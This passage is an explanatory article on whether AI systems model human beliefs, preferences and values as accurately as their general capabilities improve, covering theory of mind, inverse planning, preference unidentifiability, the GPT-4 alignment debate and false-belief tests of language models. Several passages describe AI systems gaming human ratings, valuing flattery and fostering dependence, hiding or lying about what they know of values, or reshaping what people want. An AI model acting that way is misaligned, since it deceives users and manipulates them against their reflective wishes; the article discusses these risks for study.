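# How accurately AI systems model human beliefs, preferences and values, compared with their general capabilities

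## The question, its terms, and how well people read one another

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that works with people needs some model of what they believe, what they want and what they would object to. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the human ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. AI researchers study the corresponding ability in machines under several headings, including social reasoning, preference learning and the simulation of survey respondents. The common question is whether a system's accuracy about people keeps up with its general capability, meaning whatever its scores on broad tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming have in common. The two could differ, since a system may write excellent code and still misunderstand what the person who asked for it wanted. This matters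 for safety because some proposals for controlling AI have the system act on its own estimate of human preferences, so an error in the estimate would lead it to act wrongly.

### Accuracy, use and motivation

Suppose a woman has written to her brother, after two years of silence, about selling their late father's house. She asks an AI assistant to shorten the letter, and by most standards it does the job well. It halves the length, moves the price and the deadline to the top, and corrects a mistake about tax. It also cuts a rambling paragraph in which she apologises for missing the funeral, even though she wrote the letter to make that apology.

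The edited letter does not show what went wrong. The assistant may have misunderstood the writer and taken the letter for a business matter. One could check this by asking it what she cares about most and comparing its answer with hers. Or it may have understood her, and would have named the reconciliation if asked, but did not use that knowledge when editing. A less comfortable possibility is that training had rewarded the assistant for edits that users rate highly on a first reading. It could then have understood her, used that understanding, and still produced the crisp letter because crisp letters earn good ratings.

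Having an accurate model of a person, using that model, and being disposed to act on the person's behalf are separate things, and each needs its own evidence. A correct answer to a quiz about other minds is evidence only of accuracy. Failures also need different remedies. More information about the woman would correct a false picture of her, but it would only make an assistant that works for ratings better at getting them.

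### Beliefs, intentions, preferences and values

A belief is something a person takes to be true, rightly or wrongly. The woman believes that her brother is still angry. An intention is a course of action a person has decided on, such as her plan to send the letter this week. A preference is a ranking of options, which observers can infer from what people say or what they choose. The woman states a preference when she asks for a shorter letter, then reveals a conflicting one when she reads the result and puts the apology back. Neither is automatically her real preference, because people speak loosely and also choose in haste, from habit or by mistake.

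A value is a standard that a person endorses on reflection and that explains many separate preferences. If the woman holds that family comes before property, that would explain both the apology and her willingness to accept a low offer from her brother. A system could predict many of her choices without representing any such standard, but it would then have little basis for predicting a new kind of choice.

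### Where a language model's picture of people comes from

Most of the systems in question are large language models. Developers first train a base model to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text. Much of that text consists of people explaining, defending and describing themselves and each other, so predicting it well requires learning a lot about what people tend to believe and want. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. They typically train it on examples of good answers, then ask human raters to compare alternative answers to the same request. They use these judgments to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs people prefer, and use its scores to adjust the assistant.

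A machine can therefore be right or wrong about people in two places, the base model and the reward model. The base model has a diffuse knowledge of humanity as it appears in writing. The reward model estimates something much narrower, which is what raters pick when they see two answers side by side, and training pushes the assistant's behaviour towards that estimate. Even if the estimate is accurate for the raters, it can be wrong about the woman with the letter.

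A system's accuracy also depends partly on ordinary software. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides a system that acts in the world into a language model and a "harness", the code that constructs prompts, calls outside tools and keeps track of the state of a task. If the harness never passes the woman's earlier messages to the model, the model can't recover what was in them, however much social insight it has.

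### The Sally-Anne task

The Sally-Anne task is a standard psychological test of whether someone can represent another person's belief at all. A child watches a short scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, since Sally did not see the move. A child who points to the box has given the marble's actual location instead of where Sally believes it is.

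The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child who didn't understand that Sally has beliefs could answer correctly just by remembering where the marble was. A false-belief task is any test in which the right answer depends on a character's mistaken belief. In the earliest one, from 1983, a puppet named Maxi is away when his mother moves his chocolate from one cupboard to another. No child between three and four answered correctly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997). A meta-analysis of 178 studies confirmed that children usually start passing such tasks between the ages of three and five, according to Simply Psychology's *What Is Theory Of Mind In Psychology?* Second-order reasoning, about what one person thinks another person thinks, develops at around six or seven.

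Researchers have since given language models many versions of these stories, so the task's known weaknesses apply to those tests too. The child has the unusual role of a spectator answering a question about a third party. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on theory-theory argue that success in that role reveals little about how, or how often, people reason about beliefs in everyday interactions. Most of the children came from Western, industrialised societies. Older children who pass still have trouble with how people acquire beliefs and how beliefs combine with desires.

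### How people do it

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how people correctly predict what Sally will do, and the answer affects what a machine would need in order to do the same.

Theory-theory is the view that people apply a tacit theory of minds, made up of rules of thumb that link perception, belief, desire and action. One rule is roughly that someone who wants an outcome and believes a certain action will bring it about will, other things being equal, decide on that action. If I know that you want a newspaper and believe the corner shop sells them, I can work out where you are going. Some theory-theorists think children build up these rules from evidence, as scientists do, while others think much of the theory is innate.

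This account is encouraging for machines, because a theory is a body of information, and a system could acquire it from text without resembling a human being in any other way. The difficulty is that the theory's rules hold only "other things being equal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a rule that little Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar. People see at once that in some situations finding a dollar would leave Jimmy unmoved or even upset him, and it is far from obvious that they see this by consulting further rules.

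Simulation theorists think people see it by imagining themselves in Jimmy's place. On this view, a chess player predicts an opponent's move by pretending to have the opponent's aims and beliefs, deciding what to do on that basis, and attributing the decision to the opponent. The player doesn't need a store of general knowledge about how people think. The philosopher Alvin Goldman divides the process into three stages. The simulator enters a pretend state, recognises by introspection what kind of state it is, and then judges that the other person is in it.

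The simulation account predicts a particular error. The simplest simulation credits the other person with one's own current state of mind. Adjusting it means holding back one's own knowledge and tastes, which takes effort, so people should often adjust too little and attribute to others what they themselves would think. People do make this error, but theory-theorists can explain it too. Huntington's disease provides better evidence for simulation. People with the disease have difficulty both experiencing disgust and recognising it in faces, although their perception and their knowledge about disgust are intact. However, they can still recognise disgust from other visual cues. The philosopher Luca Barlassina concludes from this pattern that people use both simulation and theory.

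The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected early on that simulation covertly relies on theory. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what I imagine will depend on what I know about physics, and he saw no reason why pretending to be another person should be different. The simulationists Jane Heal and Goldman replied that I can use my own mind to simulate yours because the two work in the same way. But they conceded that a system trying to simulate something radically unlike itself, such as a person imagining being a bridge, has to be guided by a theory.

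An AI system appears to be in that position with respect to people. It has no grief of its own to draw on when it reads the letter about the funeral. In Heal's example, to predict how you will feel after taking a drug, I have to know what the drug does, because I cannot work it out from your beliefs. A machine may need that kind of knowledge about tiredness, embarrassment and much else that people infer from their own experience. However, language models learn by producing what human writers would have produced, and continuing a text in a character's voice looks a good deal like simulation. Whether a model works enough like a human mind for this to be reliable is an empirical question that the philosophical dispute does not settle. The characteristic error could carry over in any case, so that a model that knows the tax code may write as though its user did too.

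### Fast tracking and slow reasoning

Apperly and Butterfill (2009), in *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?*, propose that people have two systems for reading minds, whereas both of these theories make it sound like one skill. They argue that reading minds has to meet conflicting demands. In a conversation or a football match, people must track what others know quickly and still have attention left for what they are doing. In a courtroom or a negotiation, they must reason about minds as flexibly as they reason about anything else. The system that meets the first demand is efficient but inflexible and appears early in life. The system that meets the second is flexible but demanding, and it develops later without replacing the first.

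Apperly and Butterfill model their account of belief reasoning on how people handle number. Fourteen-month-old infants who see three objects go into a box tend to reach in three times, but after seeing four go in they tend to reach only once. Adults show much the same limit of three or four when they have to judge quickly or are prevented from counting. People overcome this limit by learning arithmetic, which takes years of schooling. Apperly and Butterfill call such a breakdown point a "signature limit" because it shows which system is at work. For beliefs, *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* (2016) describes the efficient system as one that uses a minimal model of the mind and tracks only "belief-like states". In later versions of the account, this system can register where someone last saw an object, but it fails when the person is mistaken about what the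 object is.

Part of the original evidence for two systems has since weakened. Apperly and Butterfill wanted to explain, among other things, why three-year-olds fail spoken false-belief tasks when fifteen-month-olds look longer if an actor reaches for an object she could not have known was there. A Simply Psychology review updated in October 2026 describes the infant findings as disputed, since large replications and a 2019 meta-analysis found the effects weak and inconsistent. A rival explanation for any remaining effects is that infants have the concept of belief from the start, and younger children fail the spoken task because they lack the necessary memory, language or self-control. The case for two systems now relies more on evidence from adults, who judge beliefs sometimes automatically and sometimes with effort.

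This work is useful for evaluating AI models whether or not they contain either system. If people can succeed on one test format and fail on another, a model's success on a written puzzle is weak evidence that it will keep track of what a user knows while editing a letter. Researchers can also apply Apperly and Butterfill's method to models by varying the task until performance breaks down and noting where that happens.

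### Inverse planning

Computer scientists and psychologists have a more exact way of describing the inference from behaviour to mind. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start from the observation that planning runs from goals to actions. Given what someone wants and how the world is laid out, one can compute what they ought to do. Inverse planning runs the computation backwards and asks which goals would have made the observed actions sensible. In symbols,

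P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The left side is the probability of a goal once one has seen the actions. It is proportional to the probability that someone with that goal would act in this way, multiplied by how likely the goal was beforehand. People do not always take the best action, so the first factor needs a rule that allows for error. The usual one is

P(a | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of a),

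where the value of an action is how well it serves the goal. The number β, beta, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random. As β grows, the person takes the best action almost every time. Researchers call this noisy rationality.

Suppose the assistant editing the letter considers only two goals the woman might have, brevity (with a prior probability of 0.8) and making peace (0.2). After the assistant cuts the apology, she can put it back or leave it out. Leaving it out has value 0 under either goal. Putting it back has value −1 if she wants brevity and +2 if she wants peace. With β = 1, the probability that she puts it back is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + 1), or about 0.27, if she wants brevity, and e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88, if she wants peace. If she puts it back, multiplying by the priors gives 0.215 for brevity and 0.176 for peace, so the probability that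 she wants peace rises from 20% to 45%. If the assistant cuts the apology again and she restores it again, the probability rises to 73%.

| β | Chance she restores it if she wants brevity | Chance she restores it if she wants peace | Probability that she wants peace, after one restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.998 | 84% |

Observers will therefore draw quite different conclusions from the same click, depending on how careful they think she is. An observer who assumes β = 3 when she is tired and clicking half at random will be confident without good reason. This is a simple case of a misspecified human model, which is a false assumption about how people choose that distorts what an observer infers from their choices.

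Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. In their first experiment, 16 volunteers watched a dot move through a simple maze on a grid of 17 by 9 squares, with three possible destinations marked A, B and C. The researchers told them the dot was an intelligent alien with a goal. The animation stopped at chosen points, and the volunteers rated how likely each destination was. The researchers then compared the ratings from 99 such displays with several versions of the model: one in which the goal never changes, one in which it can change along the way, one that allows for stops en route, and a crude rule that uses only the latest step.

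The version with changeable goals fitted best, with β set to 2 and a one-in-four chance of a new goal after each step. In one comparison, the dot moved around a wall towards A and B. When the wall was solid, people judged A and B about equally likely to be its goal. When the wall had a gap, they rated B less likely well before the dot turned, presumably because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

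The experiment measured how well the model matches human judgments, but it could not test whether those judgments were correct, because the dots had no minds. The displays also showed every possible goal. In real life, observers have to think of the possible goals themselves, and they cannot infer one they haven't considered. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, report that when observers cannot explain an intentional movement by any outside goal, they take the movement itself to be the goal, as with dancing or ritual. An apology can also be its own goal, since the woman may want to have said it whatever her brother does about the house.

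A machine can do inverse planning without a human mind if it has a realistic list of goals, sensible priors and an accurate account of how people fall short of the best choice. People have some of this knowledge because they are human, but a machine has to learn it, and the formula doesn't specify from what source.

### How accurate people are

People do not come near perfect insight into one another, so it would be unfair to expect it of machines. The usual measure of this insight is empathic accuracy. Simpson, Oriña and Ickes (2003), in *When Accuracy Hurts, and When It Helps*, videotaped married couples trying to resolve a problem in their marriage. Each spouse then watched the tape and wrote down what they had thought and felt. In studies of this type, each person also guesses what the partner was thinking at those moments, and judges score the guesses against what the partner wrote.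 The partner's own report is about the best standard available, but it leaves out whatever the partner did not notice or did not care to write down.

Scores on such measures depend on more than skill. In five experiments with 1,772 participants, Kraus (2017) found that people read others' emotions more accurately from the voice alone than from sight alone or from sight and sound together. The later experiments suggest that closer attention to the voice is one reason. People also don't always want to know what others think or feel. In situations that couples saw as threatening to their relationship, misreading one's partner was associated with greater satisfaction. *Reading thoughts and feelings in other people* (Blanke and Riediger, 2019) describes this earlier finding as a case of "motivated inaccuracy". A low human score may therefore understate what the person could have worked out.

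The most persistent error is egocentrism. People anchor on their own view of a situation and tend to adjust too little for the other person's, especially when they lack time, attention or inclination. Adults do this even on a version of the false-belief task. They read that Vicki put her violin in the blue container and that her sister moved it to the red one while Vicki was out. Then they estimate the probability that Vicki will look first in each of four containers. Any probability they assign to the red container because they know the violin is there counts as egocentrism.

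*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on perspective-taking, which means working out how things look to someone with different knowledge or interests. Fifteen of them used standard tests with strangers, in which participants named the emotion in a face or posture, chose the word that fits a pair of eyes, told real smiles from fake ones, or detected lies. Participants instructed to take the other person's perspective tried harder to do so, but were slightly less accurate than those given no such instruction, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That overall effect is statistically clear, but it should not carry much weight, since most of the individual experiments showed no reliable difference and one test of fake smiles gave opposite results on two occasions. The experiments are fairly good evidence against the large benefit that most people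 expect. In a survey of 336 people, 68% expected that an instruction to put oneself in the other's shoes would improve performance on tests of social judgment. Nine further experiments, many of them with partners or friends who knew much more about each other, found no consistent gain either.

Eyal and colleagues explain this by distinguishing bias from accuracy. Someone who stops projecting their own opinions onto another person has to guess on some other basis, which may be no more accurate, and may be less accurate when the two people agree. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which spouses would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately had they projected their own. Many earlier experiments had picked situations where the two sides were known to differ, such as buyers and sellers, so any move away from one's own view looked like insight.

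The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. In each of 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, one person predicted how the other would respond to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some used whatever strategy they liked. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about either half or all of the statements.

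| What the predictor did | Exactly right, out of 20 | Correlation of predicted with actual answers | Number the predictor believed were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy | 4.9 | 0.50 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 0.39 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 0.65 and 0.66 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all | 8.6 | 0.81 | 14.8 |

Random guessing on a seven-point scale would get about three of the 20 exactly right, so after ten years of living together, these people got about two more right than chance. The correlation of 0.50 makes them look more accurate, but it mixes two kinds of knowledge. One is knowledge of the item mean, the average answer that people give to a question. Almost everyone agrees with some statements, so a predictor who knows only the item means will score above zero. The other is knowledge of how a particular person departs from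 the average. Individual fidelity, which is harder to achieve, is how well predictions match those departures. Both kinds matter when researchers measure a machine's simulation fidelity, the closeness of its predicted answers or choices to those of real people, and a single overall correlation cannot separate them.

Asking helped, but couples who discussed half of the statements improved only on that half. Eyal and colleagues had chosen unrelated statements, which left little to generalise from, and related ones might have given a different result. Even the couples who asked about every statement got fewer than half exactly right, because they still had to turn a spoken answer into a number. Their predictions were also closer to their own opinions than those of couples given no particular strategy, with a correlation of 0.53 against 0.35. That would make sense if partners agree more than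 they think. Comparisons with machines depend heavily on which row of the table is used for human performance, since a model that has read a person's earlier answers is in the position of someone who has asked.

Predictors could barely tell how well they were doing. Across all groups, they believed they had about 14 answers right but had 6. The number a predictor claimed was nearly unrelated to the number they got right. Those who had asked their partners reported no more confidence than those who had guessed. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of this literature, also concludes that asking is the most widely effective way to become more accurate about another mind, and that people seem largely unable to tell, while trying to understand someone, when they are using a method that works.

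## Theoretical arguments on whether human values are harder to learn than other facts

People can make requests of each other partly because they can leave so much unsaid. A woman having a letter edited might tell the editor to keep the apology, but she wouldn't think to add that the letter shouldn't insult her brother. Writers who think values are unusually hard for a machine to learn often start with how much people leave unsaid.

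### The burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a wheelchair user whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The user has a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time repeatedly until a specified outcome occurs. It doesn't take instructions in English, so the user identifies the mother with a photograph and asks for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

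The user wanted her alive, unhurt, not terrified, and still in touch with her family. The user would give up the family dog to save her, but would rather not. Yudkowsky compares adding such conditions one at a time to teaching a machine arithmetic by listing sums. The thesis that human value is complex holds that a complete description of everything a person would judge good or bad is finite but long, and that no single principle, such as happiness or reproductive fitness, sums it up.

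The story also shows how hard it is to check whether a machine has got values right. The Outcome Pump has a Regret Button, and the device steers away from any future in which the user presses it. A burning beam crushes the user before they can reach the button, so the device does not rule out that outcome. A program can check a proof line by line, but the closest equivalent for values is the reaction of the people concerned, who may be misinformed, swayed by flattery or, like the user in the story, killed before they can object.

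Complexity alone doesn't make values harder to learn than other facts. English usage is complex too, and language models learned it from examples without a complete set of written rules. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) draws the modest conclusion that an AI has to learn values because nobody can write them out by hand. The lack of a way to check answers about values is a more serious problem, since a learner improves by finding out where it was wrong.

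### One set of actions, three sets of values

Inverse planning infers people's goals from their actions, but the observer must first assume how reliably people choose what is best for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could conclude without that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. The reward function R scores each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner p turns R into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. The policy π lists what the person would do in every situation. An observer has to find a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann make this task as easy as they can by assuming that the observer already knows π perfectly.

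Suppose the woman puts the apology back whenever the assistant cuts it. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Score for restoring it | Score for leaving it out | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score | Restores it |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score | Restores it |
| Indifferent to reward | 0 | 0 | Restores it whatever the scores | Restores it |

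The same construction works for any number of situations. If whatever she does scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a planner that picks the highest score reproduces all of her behavior. If every score is made negative and the planner picks the lowest, it reproduces the same behavior. The explanations differ only when an assistant acts on her behalf. The assistant should protect the apology if she is rational, but delete it if she is anti-rational, because in that case she has always acted against her own wishes. If she is indifferent, it doesn't matter what the assistant does.

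Asking a woman what she wants doesn't help to infer her preferences, because her answer is also an action, and an anti-rational person acts against her own preferences. If she were anti-rational and dreaded a reconciliation, she would say that she longed for one.

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. Doubling every score, for example, leaves her ranking of the options as it was. But the ambiguity in the table can be very costly. The regret of a machine's policy m, under a given reward function, is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of m. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which holds for any m:

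max over R of Reg(m, R) ≥ ½ × max over m′ and R of Reg(m′, R).

For any choice an AI system makes, there is a reward function consistent with a person's behaviour under which that choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right explanation

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This preference gives little reason to reject the theory that the woman is anti-rational, even though that theory sounds needlessly odd. A standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. By this measure, the anti-rational theory is barely more complex than the ordinary one, because a program that describes a planner and a reward function needs only two more minus signs to describe their opposites.

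Explanations that nobody would accept also score well on this measure. Any planner and reward function that fit together generate the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. A few lines of code are enough to build each explanation in the table from the policy, so these explanations are about as short as any can be. In a short talk on the result, Armstrong describes one of them, in which humans are fully rational and every decision anyone makes is the best they could have made.

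A believable account of the woman has to state which of her actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. To illustrate the detail required, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include this bias, explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and state how strong it is in a particular person. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. It is therefore plausible that a believable account is longer than the ones in the table, but Armstrong and Mindermann offer that only as a conjecture. Even if the conjecture is false, the problem of the minus signs arises in any programming language where a minus sign adds little to the length of a program.

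Some critics think the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and starting conditions, and absurd pairs of these would also fit, such as one that specifies the whole history in the starting conditions. Yet nobody concludes that physics is unlearnable. The parallel seems fair, but the choice of pair matters less in physics. Two pairs that generate the same history make the same predictions about it, so someone who wants only those predictions can use either. An assistant has to separate the reward function from the planner and act on it, so its behavior depends on which pair it uses.

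*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* responds to a different objection, from a commenter called Veedrac, that even if simplicity fails to distinguish two formulas, it may still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who "nega-competently" pursues a bad one. The paper replies that a preference is an interpretation people instinctively adopt towards one another, rather than a fact about the world, and that it feels like a fact because the interpretation is instinctive. The objection still has some force, because a person who worked out the best option and then did the opposite would presumably need some brain mechanism for doing so. But an observer looking for that mechanism would first have to decide which brain activity counts as wanting.

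Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they make, and that these assumptions do not come from observation. A machine would also need some of these "normative assumptions". Their result limits how accurately a machine can infer a person's values, but not how well it can predict what the person will do, since it starts from an observer who can already predict all of the person's behavior. The result has no bearing on the machine's motivation.

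### Which departures are mistakes

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues less formally for a similar view. His "easy goal inference problem" assumes a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers the problem wide open even with these advantages.

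Learning a person's values becomes difficult when an AI system is supposed to do better than the person. If a woman writes a business letter with a wrong tax figure and a rambling apology, a perfect model of how she writes would reproduce both. To improve on the letter, an assistant has to treat the tax figure as an error and the apology as something she meant, although a good business letter would contain neither. More data about her behaviour would improve the predictions without showing which parts of the letter are errors. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair".

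Researchers tend to use simple models of human error, such as noisy rationality. Christiano accepts that such a model can work for driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. He also expects ordinary progress in AI to bring fairly good predictions of human behaviour. His argument is therefore compatible with AI simulating people accurately, but it casts doubt on whether anyone can infer a person's values from good predictions of their behaviour.

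In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

### What a reader of human text can learn

People often judge each other's conduct in writing, for example in reviews, advice columns, court rulings and apologies. A base model will better predict the next words of an apology if it represents what the writer did, why the other person minded, and what both would count as making amends. Its training therefore rewards knowledge of values in the same way that it rewards knowledge of chemistry.

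This offers a way around part of the unidentifiability result. The assumptions people make about one another are facts that a model can learn, such as when readers would call something a slip and when they would call it a considered choice. The model doesn't have to prove that the anti-rational woman is impossible if it knows that nobody would describe her that way. But what the model learns is human opinion about values, including the disagreements that Armstrong and Mindermann list, so somebody still has to decide whose opinion counts. That decision may not matter much for the letter, since most people would agree about the apology, but it would matter a great deal in designing a city.

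John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) examines whether a sufficiently powerful learner would pick up human values without anyone training it to. It might if human values are a natural abstraction, which is a category that different learners arrive at because the pattern exists in the world. For example, people and image-recognition networks both appear to have a category for trees, and neither has one for things that are either a head or a thumb. Human values might be a natural abstraction because anyone trying to predict events on Earth, without the computing power to simulate every brain, would need some compact notion of what people want. Wentworth nevertheless put the chance of ending up with aligned AI by default at only about 10%.

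The natural abstractions argument is more doubtful for values than for trees. Wentworth later put at least 85% probability on the claim that natural abstractions exist and include the things people care about, but was less sure that human values are themselves a natural category. An assistant could understand very well what a brother, a house and an apology are and still be wrong about how a particular person ranks them. Training a model to predict what people write and do also favours whichever concept predicts it best, and that concept might be closer to what people approve of in public than to the standards they would endorse on reflection.

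### The dispute over GPT-4

By 2023, people could test some of these arguments on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It gave sensible answers to everyday moral questions and generally did what its users meant. Barnett argued that this should make Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic about alignment.

Barnett argued that MIRI had expected developers to struggle to specify a function that people can consult openly and that separates good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person does. Barnett did not accuse MIRI of predicting that AI would fail to understand people. A machine that understood values might still lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 answered when asked. As evidence of the older expectation, Barnett cites a 2017 talk on AI alignment by Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares described a scene from the film *Fantasia*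 in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and he called this a pretty realistic picture of AI.

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that predicting human approval had never seemed hard for a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), and that the hard part was shaping what such a system pursues. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because developers would have to instill a long, detailed target in the system's preferences, and they don't know how to instill even a simple one reliably. In May 2024 he made the same point in a note added to the 2007 essay.

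Another participant suggested that, on Barnett's view, the target no longer had to be long, since a short piece of code could call GPT and ask it what is good. Barnett accepted this as a fair summary. A critic replied that code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up is just as short, and nobody thinks it would solve the problem. Others objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model inside the system could share all of the system's information. This would make the advice better, but it would not by itself make the system follow the advice.

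The historical evidence partly supports both sides. The Outcome Pump can't understand English, so a fluent language model doesn't contradict the story about it. But Barnett quotes someone conceding that neither they nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language so well before it matched people in general science. A later reviewer of Barnett's post recalls a common belief in 2007 that only a superintelligence could extract human values in a usable form, by which time it would be too late to help. If that belief was common, the timing turned out better than many people had feared.

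A year later Barnett restated the point in terms of behaviour, arguing that language models usually do what users mean as well as understand it. This is evidence about how models use their knowledge of what people want and, to some extent, about their motivation, so replying that a machine may know what people want without caring is not enough. One commenter asked what observation could show that a model only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Another, Vojta Kovarik, defended MIRI's reading but agreed that current models do care about people's preferences. Kovarik doubted whether this would survive in powerful systems under heavy optimisation, but wrote that the doubt would shrink if, for example, users could not talk a model out of its safeguards even without separate filters on its inputs and outputs. That would test the model's motivation, which a quiz on moral knowledge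 cannot do.

### Errors that reality corrects

Some alignment researchers expect good reasoning to carry over to new situations more reliably than good conduct, because mistakes in reasoning are easier for a model to recognize as mistakes. Suppose training has left a model with a habit of guessing that logarithms begin with the digit 2. If it uses a wrong logarithm to model a suspension bridge in a storm, its results will be inconsistent, and a model with almost any goal has reason to find the error. Now suppose the trainers meant to reward kindness, but their ratings also rewarded flattery, and the model came to value seeming kind and making people dependent on it. If the model notices this desire, nothing outside the model marks it as an error, so the model will judge it by its other desires.

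Human evolution is a parallel. People inherited a surge of adrenaline that helps against a tiger but hurts in a maths test, so they try to calm down during the test. They also inherited a desire for sex, which evolved because it led to reproduction. People who use condoms know this, but few consider it a reason to stop using them.

This argument is about motivation, and it applies only partly to knowledge of values. The assistant's belief that the woman wants a short letter implies a prediction that one will please her. Her anger would expose the mistake, much as a failed bridge exposes a wrong logarithm. But the feedback is weaker. She may send the letter without rereading it, and if she complains, the assistant learns what displeased her but must rely on normative assumptions to infer what she would endorse on reflection. An assistant that already wanted to serve her would look for better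 evidence, while one trained only on ratings would have little reason to. Motivation can therefore affect accuracy, even though the two need separate tests.

### From simulating people to caring about them

Kaj Sotala's preference fulfillment hypothesis holds that caring about someone means simulating them and finding it rewarding when they get what they want. Sotala points out that people simulate one another all the time. For example, two people carrying a table across a room will each take the end that keeps the total distance short, without discussing it. As an example of caring, Sotala has no particular interest in dolls but enjoys the thought of a friend who collects them finding a new one. If kindness works like this, an AI that simulates people well enough to follow their instructions already has most of what it needs to be kind, and progress in capability would bring alignment closer.

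The main objection is that the one missing component, which would make the AI value what it models, is the whole difficulty. A capable AI will also have a clear concept of not killing everyone, and one could equally propose a component that makes it value that. Nobody has shown how to find the right simulation inside a trained network and attach value to it. Sotala's own example of two people carrying a table also supports this objection. If one is a despot and the other a servant, the servant takes the longer path, and even a servant who hates his master has to model the master's wishes closely to avoid punishment.

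Sotala answers that the right kind of training might produce the component naturally, as training on text produced a surprisingly good grasp of language, and that infants seem to have something like it very early. This is a reasonable guess about training, but it doesn't follow from good simulation. Human infants also differ from language models in a way that may matter, because if simulation theorists are right about how people understand one another, a human mind may easily feel another person's pain as its own.

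A system that did have the component could still go wrong as it grew more powerful. While it is weak, an assistant that aims to satisfy people's preferences behaves much like a kind one. With more power, it could satisfy them more easily by changing what people want, or it could prevent the preferences they happen to have today from changing. To avoid both, it would have to identify which changes of mind the woman would accept as her own.

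## Tests with stories about what characters believe

The simplest way to test whether a language model has learned how people's minds work is to give it a short story and ask what a character thinks. Most of these tests are based on the Sally-Anne task. Researchers have produced many of them because they are cheap to run and easy to mark, but like any quiz about other minds, they measure only accuracy.

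### GPT-4 and the transparent bag

In a study circulated in 2023 and published in 2024, the psychologist Michal Kosinski compared the performance of 11 language models with earlier results from children. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks so that the models could not answer from memory. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in the models or the classic tasks do not measure it even in people (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*).

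In one type of task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, so after reading the label she believes it contains chocolate. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, made the bag transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn, so she should believe the bag contains popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original version but still answered "chocolate" when the bag was transparent. Ullman concluded that the models probably did not have theory of mind.

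James Strachan and colleagues (2024) then gave a wider set of tests to GPT-4 and to human participants. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outscored them on irony and other non-literal speech. People also did worse on altered stories like Ullman's, but the models' scores fell much further. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report in *Understanding Large Language Models* that critics replied that GPT-4 had probably seen many of the published tests in training. GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on ToMBench, a set of questions that another team wrote from scratch.

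All of this concerns GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers have since replaced several times over.

### What newer models get right

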